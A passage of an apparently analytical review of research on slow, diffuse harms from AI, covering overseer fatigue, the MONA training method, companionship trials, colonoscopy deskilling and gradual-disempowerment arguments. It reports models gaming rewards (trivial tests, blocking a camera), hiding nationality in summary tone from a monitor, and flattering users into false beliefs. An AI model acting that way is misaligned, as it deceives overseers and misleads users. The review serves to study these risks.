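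An overseer's fatigue could reverse what training rewards. Suppose that 5% of an agent's long, careful plans contain a serious mistake, compared with 15% of its short, confident ones. An alert overseer who catches 80% of the mistakes and approves everything else will approve 96% of the careful plans and 88% of the confident ones. A tired overseer who catches only 20% will approve 99% and 97%, which cuts the careful plans' advantage from eight percentage points to two. If the tired overseer also rejected 3% of the careful plans for being tedious to read, they would approve the confident plans more often.

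Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and have not tested it, but they cite evidence for some of its parts. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and people prefer models that validate them and trust those models more. The loop also requires developers to train on unchecked approvals from tired users, and it is unclear how many do.

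One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise while it works. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point seems stronger, because fast change could also bring better tools for checking an agent's work.

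Another objection is that training on people's preferences could fix the problem, since users can give low ratings to agents that make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tired users may like the features that weaken their judgement. They would accept approvals as part of oversight only if developers checked them against an independent measure of the oversight's quality. For example, developers could plant known mistakes in an agent's work and record how many the overseer catches. They could then give less weight to approvals from people who missed the planted mistakes, although this would not help with mistakes that nobody knows how to plant.

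Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from AI models, which do not get tired. That would weaken this loop, but it would also remove some of the people who might notice a problem.

### Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

Hindsight feedback gives the rater more information about what happened later, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping later results out of training. They worry that a system could learn to take an early step because it raises a later step's score in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

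In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes this total as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, training makes only this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + a

The approval *a* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The system gets no credit for rewards that a step brings about later, so it can learn to plan ahead only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

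Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model acted as the overseer and checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then passed them with bad programs. With MONA, it got lower scores in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it had not seen.

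In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. After training with MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

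This looks like the concealment in Google's run, but the penalty does not seem to have caused it. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left nationality out. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third task, a program on a simple simulated grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Programs that optimised many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first for a second reward. With MONA, the program pushed in one block and stopped.

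A system trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move beforehand, so MONA would probably not have taught it. In early 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate, but did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

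The results also depend on the overseer's foresight. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid task, the program had to optimise further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a range long enough for the program to succeed but too short for it to learn to cheat.

MONA also cannot prevent a fault that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering answer gets a good rating at once. MONA would therefore not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery or the shopping chatbot's false claims, though hindsight feedback did reduce the false claims.

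### Which remedy suits slow harm?

Farquhar and colleagues argue against using hindsight feedback for very capable future systems, because it makes the reward depend on outcomes again. To show the danger, they replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with a simulated outcome. An unchanging copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score of that decision determined the summary's reward. Again, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through tone, and the copy responded to it.

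This is a real warning, but the loan task's outcome score was faulty because it rewarded decisions that used nationality. In the shopping task, the score reflected what the customer wanted. Hindsight feedback should be safer when the outcome measure is good and the system can't tamper with it. Neither group tested the other's main concern. Liang and colleagues did not train agents on long tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues did not try to reduce sycophancy.

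Hindsight feedback works for slow harm only if someone can wait for the outcome or simulate it well. MONA gives no weight to anything that happens after the current step, so a late harm affects training only if the overseer foresees it and withholds approval. An overseer in 1950 would probably have approved the drug DES, which later caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it.

MONA could still prevent one kind of slow harm. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on each user's ratings over many weeks, and lonely, dependent users gave higher ratings. Ordinary training could reward the chatbot for making its users dependent, because later ratings would count towards its earlier answers. MONA would remove that reward if each step were a single answer. It would not prevent dependence that arose as a side effect of answers people liked immediately. Neither MONA nor ordinary training can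 train against that effect until someone has measured it in people who have used chatbots for months.

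## Trials and observational studies of people who use AI for months

Researchers have begun to measure how people change over weeks or months of using AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign chatbots to people at random, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the chatbot. These trials have typically lasted three to five weeks. Observational studies have followed people for a year or more, but participants chose how much to use AI, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may have been lonelier to begin with.

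### Trials of chatbot companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of one chatbot. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder in measured steps. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves, while the cold ones were formal. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, using scales from 0 to 100 for everything except health.

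| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | No significant difference |
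| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | No significant difference |

Ratings from the first conversation overstated the warm versions' later appeal almost threefold. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per conversation and the cold ones gained 0.19. At that rate, the two would have been rated equally about 11 conversations after the trial ended, so a developer who collected ratings for the whole month would still have chosen a warm version. Developers do seem to be making their models warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a steady increase in warmth.

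It is less clear that the warm versions did any harm. People in every group became sadder about conversations ending over the weeks, and slightly more so with the warm versions. But most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood by the chatbot each week.

The researchers looked for people who became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, because addiction can follow that pattern. They put 23% of participants in this group. About 28% would be expected if the two changes were unrelated, since 59% of participants came to like the chatbot more and 68% became more attached to it. The difference between versions is more informative. One more person fell into the group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, though the evidence for this difference is borderline (P = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

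The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.) Any average effect over four weeks was therefore probably very small, but this doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If one person in 50 had got worse by one standard deviation, the average would have changed by only 0.02 standard deviations.

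Comparing warm and cold chatbots also can't show whether using any chatbot is better than using none. Kirk and colleagues therefore recruited another 1,506 people, who had a single conversation and returned a month later. People who had discussed personal and emotional topics for a month were no better or worse off than this group, while those who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. People were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. A third of the main group had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, so for them the trial tested an extra month of use.

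Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

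With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A comparison of 78 people with 77 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.45 standard deviations. That is nine times the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' estimate for emotional health.

The chatbot does not seem to have been very habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing.

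People's own opinions may not have been a reliable guide to how the chatbot affected them. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but they did not score significantly differently on the separate questionnaire about social health. Either the questionnaire missed a real benefit, or these people overestimated how much the chatbot had helped.

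Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported several small differences between these conditions. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they report no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

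The researchers did find that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes. In the March version, the coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. This result is observational, even though the trial was randomised, because people chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but someone having a bad month might have talked more because of it. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

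Guingrich and Graziano describe a slightly longer trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people either used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks or continued their usual routines. Those who used the chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. They also reported liking the company of other people more over time.

The evidence for brief benefits is better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each use, and they underestimated how much the chatbot had helped. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones, although the improvement shrank with repetition.

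People can feel better after each conversation with a chatbot without becoming less lonely overall. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a preregistered study in which Li and colleagues compared daily texting with a supportive chatbot and with a randomly chosen stranger. Texting the stranger made people less lonely over time and worked better than the chatbot. A chatbot that does no direct harm could therefore still leave people worse off if they use it in place of something that helps more. They would be unlikely to notice, because they would feel better after every conversation.

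### Following companionship for a year

Observational studies have followed people for long enough to look for slower effects. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to examine whether chatbot use came before or after loneliness.

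Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both patterns could hold if lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

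Repeated surveys can't rule out a third cause either. Someone whose marriage is breaking down might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel much lonelier by June, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and other invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively tended to continue doing so, and those still using them heavily had slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, use that was one standard deviation higher in the first survey was associated with well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower in the second. The researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being.

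The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people withdrew from their friends and turned to chatbots.

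The sample creates further problems. Almost two thirds of the participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and those who returned had started with lower well-being and used the chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but not for any they hadn't measured. All the participants had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half for more than a year. If the chatbots had made people unhappier in the first few months, the researchers would have recorded that unhappiness as the starting point. Anyone who had quit because of early harm would not have been in the study.

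In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using old Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first joined a Replika discussion. The comparison groups were matched users who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, who discussed voice assistants, or who did not post about AI assistants.

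Replika users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed grief more openly and wrote more about other people. Matching makes the groups similar in what their posts reveal, but they may still differ in events they never mentioned, such as a bereavement or a divorce. Some people may also have used Replika for months before first posting about it, so some of their "before" posts would have been written after they started.

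In interviews, 18 users described emotional support and practice at socialising, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. These accounts make it plausible that chatbots help some people and harm others. If so, the two effects could partly cancel out in an average across users.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds to the AI felt much more cared for and connected, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. Because the survey took place at one time, it can't show whether the bond changed anyone's loneliness. It does suggest that a developer who asked users whether they felt cared for would learn little about how lonely they were.

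### What happens to skills

Skill loss is easier to measure than loneliness because researchers can test people without AI before and after they have used it. Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

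Individual doctors would have struggled to notice this. On average, each performed about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period and found adenomas in seven or eight patients, compared with nine or ten at the old rate. A patient whose doctor missed an adenoma would have received a reassuring result. If the fall was real, it is a good example of diffuse harm, and measuring doctors' or patients' satisfaction would not have revealed it.

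But the software may not have caused the fall. Nobody randomised the doctors, and the periods were short. The patients may have differed between periods, and detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. If doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one growth (polyp) of 5 mm or more, which doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results, instead of patients with adenomas.

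| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: adenomas | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from before they used AI to afterwards. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

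The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period. They had also gained more than a year's practice since the start, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But Okumura and colleagues found no decline among 53 doctors in Japan who were still alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve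 without AI, and the others did not change significantly. This study was not randomised either, and Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills and hidden a loss.

The three studies do not establish whether AI weakens this skill. Any loss would matter only when the AI was absent or wrong, and it has to be weighed against the benefits when the AI works. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials, with 3,158 patients in total, and finds that trainees and less-experienced endoscopists detected more adenomas with AI. It calls for research on how well doctors who trained with AI perform without it.

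AI may also prevent cancers. HMP Global Learning Network reports a large American study comparing patients who had colonoscopies before AI came into use with patients who had them afterwards. Between 6 and 36 months after the colonoscopy, 0.21% of the earlier group had developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.11% of the later group, or about one fewer per 1,000 patients. The researchers matched the patients, but other aspects of care may have improved over the same period. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* warns that detecting more adenomas may prevent fewer cancers than expected, because many of the extra adenomas are tiny. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

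We could infer little about students who use AI to write essays from even a firm answer about colonoscopy. Spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow perceptual skill, and most of these doctors learned it before they had any help from AI.

### Conversations in ordinary use

AI companies can study far more people than a trial can recruit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement, or leading them to act against their own values.

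Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have seriously distorted someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told people who thought they were being followed that ordinary coincidences confirmed it. Someone would need to read about 3,900 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases every day.

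The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower someone, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages unchanged, over 50 or more exchanges.

These figures mostly measure potential harm, because a conversation rarely shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these two rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

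Classification errors could push the figures the other way. In tests, more than 95% of the AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the recorded severe cases of distorted reality.

Anthropic would not have spotted these conversations from users' ratings. In a separate collection of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower people received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their longer-term interests, but also say that people may really want to defer to an AI. People who choose to rate a conversation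 may also differ from those who don't.

Hindsight feedback might have revealed some of this harm. Some users who sent a message Claude had drafted came back to say that they instantly regretted it and that it "wasn't me". Hindsight feedback would have been less useful for people who had come to believe conspiracy theories, because most of them still believed them and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

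The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know the cause. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Because the researchers analysed conversations one at a time, they couldn't tell whether individual people became more dependent over time.

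### How long a delay these studies could miss

The strongest evidence on companionship comes from trials that lasted five weeks at most. Guingrich and Graziano did a follow-up survey seven weeks after people started, but they report from it only whether people kept using Replika or playing the games. All these trials would have missed a harm to well-being that took three months to develop.

The observational studies of companionship follow people for up to about a year. They might reveal a large harm in that time, but the links they report are so small that differences between heavy and light users could explain them. Half of Zhang and colleagues' participants had used Character.AI for more than a year before the first survey, so some had used it for over two years by the second. But the researchers have no measurements from before the participants started, so they can't tell how those years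 of use changed them. The longest follow-up on skills, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years and covered only colonoscopy at a single centre.

These studies therefore can't rule out harm to well-being that takes more than a year to appear, or loss of skill that takes more than three years. Some effects on health could take much longer. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death. If chatbots made some people slightly lonelier, any resulting deaths might come decades later.

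The trials and surveys also mostly recruited adults, but Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Nobody could yet have observed whether using one at 14 affects how someone forms relationships at 30, because Replika launched in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022.

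## Arguments about slow harm to whole societies

Nobody can randomly give AI to some societies and withhold it from others, so the claim that AI could slowly harm whole societies rests on arguments, imagined scenarios and comparisons with the past, which are weaker evidence than trials. Some of these arguments are better than others. They are easier to judge if each step could turn out to be false and some observation would count against them.

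### If institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling and without any sudden advance in AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
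2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less. Deliberate pressure will also lose force, since a strike achieves little if software can replace the strikers.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
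5. Trouble spreads between institutions, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
6. People could end up with no influence over what happens to them, and perhaps without food or shelter.

The argument depends most on the idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Beliefs that ruin their followers also tend to die out with them. Nobody has seen a large society without these limits, so it is hard to know how much they matter.

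Competition would make it hard to hold back, because a company or country that kept slower human decision-makers might lose to one that didn't. Making AI systems more obedient would not remove this pressure, because their owners would still be competing even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that well-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because that would depend on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

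The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway, however, has remained a democracy despite having a great deal of oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it may show only that good institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because they do little paid work, yet governments court them for their votes. A defender could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs.

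Of the five steps in learning from harm, acting on what people have found is the most at risk here. People might see clearly that they are losing influence but no longer have enough of it to stop the loss. They might also notice late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that relied on wages as a warning would see them rise for years before the collapse.

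Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would relieve poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

It would count strongly against the argument if AI did most paid work for a decade or more and governments still lost elections, gave way to protests and respected civil liberties as often as before. That would suggest that institutions serve people for reasons other than needing their work. Kulveit and colleagues mostly propose measures of how much AI is doing, such as its share of the economy or of major company decisions, which would not show whether people had lost out. They list how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement as an open research problem.

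*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces. Human control could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until commanders have given up their authority. The concept still needs a formal definition, and without one, supporters and critics can each count the same change as evidence for their side.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places the failure earlier, at the stage of noticing problems. It describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which institutions let AI allocate resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so the institutions delegate more, and people lose the skills they need to challenge the results. Each step is conjecture. The loss of skill is the easiest to test, and the evidence for it is mixed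 even among doctors performing colonoscopies.

### If small harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an accumulative risk hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken the economy, politics and security until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, have usually pictured one decisive event instead, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power.

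Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and hackers can get into ordinary household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people disbelieve what they hear, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

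In this account, correction fails mainly because it comes after society has lost much of its capacity to recover. The collapse would also be hard to attribute. Investigators could identify the cyberattack, but it would explain only why the collapse began that day. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that nobody can trace harm to a single party when it arises from interactions between several.

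Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests four ways in which AI could weaken a society's capacity to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people could buy protection from the harm and have less reason to deal with it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

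A small change could then matter a lot. Suppose a government can deal with ten serious disruptions a year and faces eight. If the number rises to nine and the government's capacity falls to eight, one problem a year goes unresolved. The backlog takes up capacity, so more problems go unresolved the next year. Someone who counted only disruptions would see the increase from eight to nine but miss the loss of capacity.

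Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

She also considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She answers that the world is complex, and that researchers should look for early warnings and simulate how the risks interact. But almost any run of bad news would fit the hypothesis, which makes it hard to refute. Recovery times would be a fairer test. If countries that used AI heavily recovered from blackouts, cyberattacks and market crashes as fast as before, their capacity to recover would not seem to be shrinking.

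Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, and acknowledges that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms. His paper therefore can't show how likely the crisis is.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society slides towards disaster with little opposition, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked opposition in the past. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals,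 who may organise better than earlier workers did.

He also doubts that AI will affect every country in the same way. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. If one country made serious mistakes, others might avoid them.

He argues that people can react to a technology before it arrives. He calls a reaction powerful enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". A prediction of disaster can then turn out false because people believed it and acted to prevent the disaster. People who act on a prediction of slow harm don't have to wait for injuries.

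The historical examples are only partly encouraging. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Textile workers later won better conditions through unions and the vote, but the mills still needed their labour, which gave them a kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove. They also suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it.

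Resistance also needs a grievance that people can see. A weaver knew which machine was taking his work, but a job applicant whom software ranks slightly too low a hundred times has nothing to protest against. Jedlička adds that when companies cut jobs, the political effect depends on whom the public blames, whether or not the public is right. A society could therefore react strongly to AI and correct the wrong thing, much as a rat made ill by a familiar food can end up avoiding a new one instead.

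Jedlička expects some people to oppose restrictions on harmful AI products because they have grown attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living. He concedes that some harms become clear only after a technology is entrenched, as with fossil fuels. Past societies often corrected themselves in time, but he warns against assuming that this will continue.

His view is also hard to test, because he thinks conflict could halt AI, speed it up or strengthen those already in power, and that nobody can predict when it will come. His view would look weaker if AI put large numbers of people out of work in several countries and their protests had no effect on how companies and governments used AI.

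### Slow adoption as time to learn

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to learn as they go. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Factories had to redesign their layouts before electricity made them much more productive, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in the statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI use has grown a good deal since then.

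Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Driverless cars improved in this way over two decades. Cruise, a driverless car company, lost its licence and fell behind a more cautious rival.

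This supports the case for gradual deployment, in which a developer releases a limited system to a few people, corrects what goes wrong and then expands. Real use reveals faults that tests miss. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Further testing on the same records could not have shown how it performed before a doctor suspected anything.

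Gradual growth also limits how many people are exposed before a slow harm appears, but only if the pauses between stages are long enough for the harm to show. A developer who waits three months before each expansion will learn only about harms that appear within three months.

People could soon trace the failures of the sepsis tool and the driverless cars to the products. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has been different. Attributing harm to it is extremely hard, researchers still disagree about its effects, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Unfortunately, the caution that slows adoption is strongest in fields such as medicine and aviation, while no safety inspection is required before someone asks a chatbot for marriage advice.

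For harm that nobody foresees, they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its cause. Governments could protect the free press, strengthen safety nets, require reports of harm and avoid depending on a few AI companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. Some of these measures help even if nobody works out what caused the harm. For example, safety nets can support workers who lose their jobs, whether the reason was AI or a recession.

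There are three main replies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could speed up change so much that institutions would have no time for slow trial and error. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Finally, Bales's four mechanisms suggest that AI could damage resilience itself. For example, a free press can't limit the effects of disinformation if people have stopped believing the press.

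Part of this disagreement is about speed, which people can measure. If important uses of AI kept taking decades to spread, late harms would have more time to appear. If those uses spread in two or three years, gradual deployment would reveal little about harms that take ten years to appear. Slow adoption would not make diffuse harms easier to see, though.

### A system that waits on purpose

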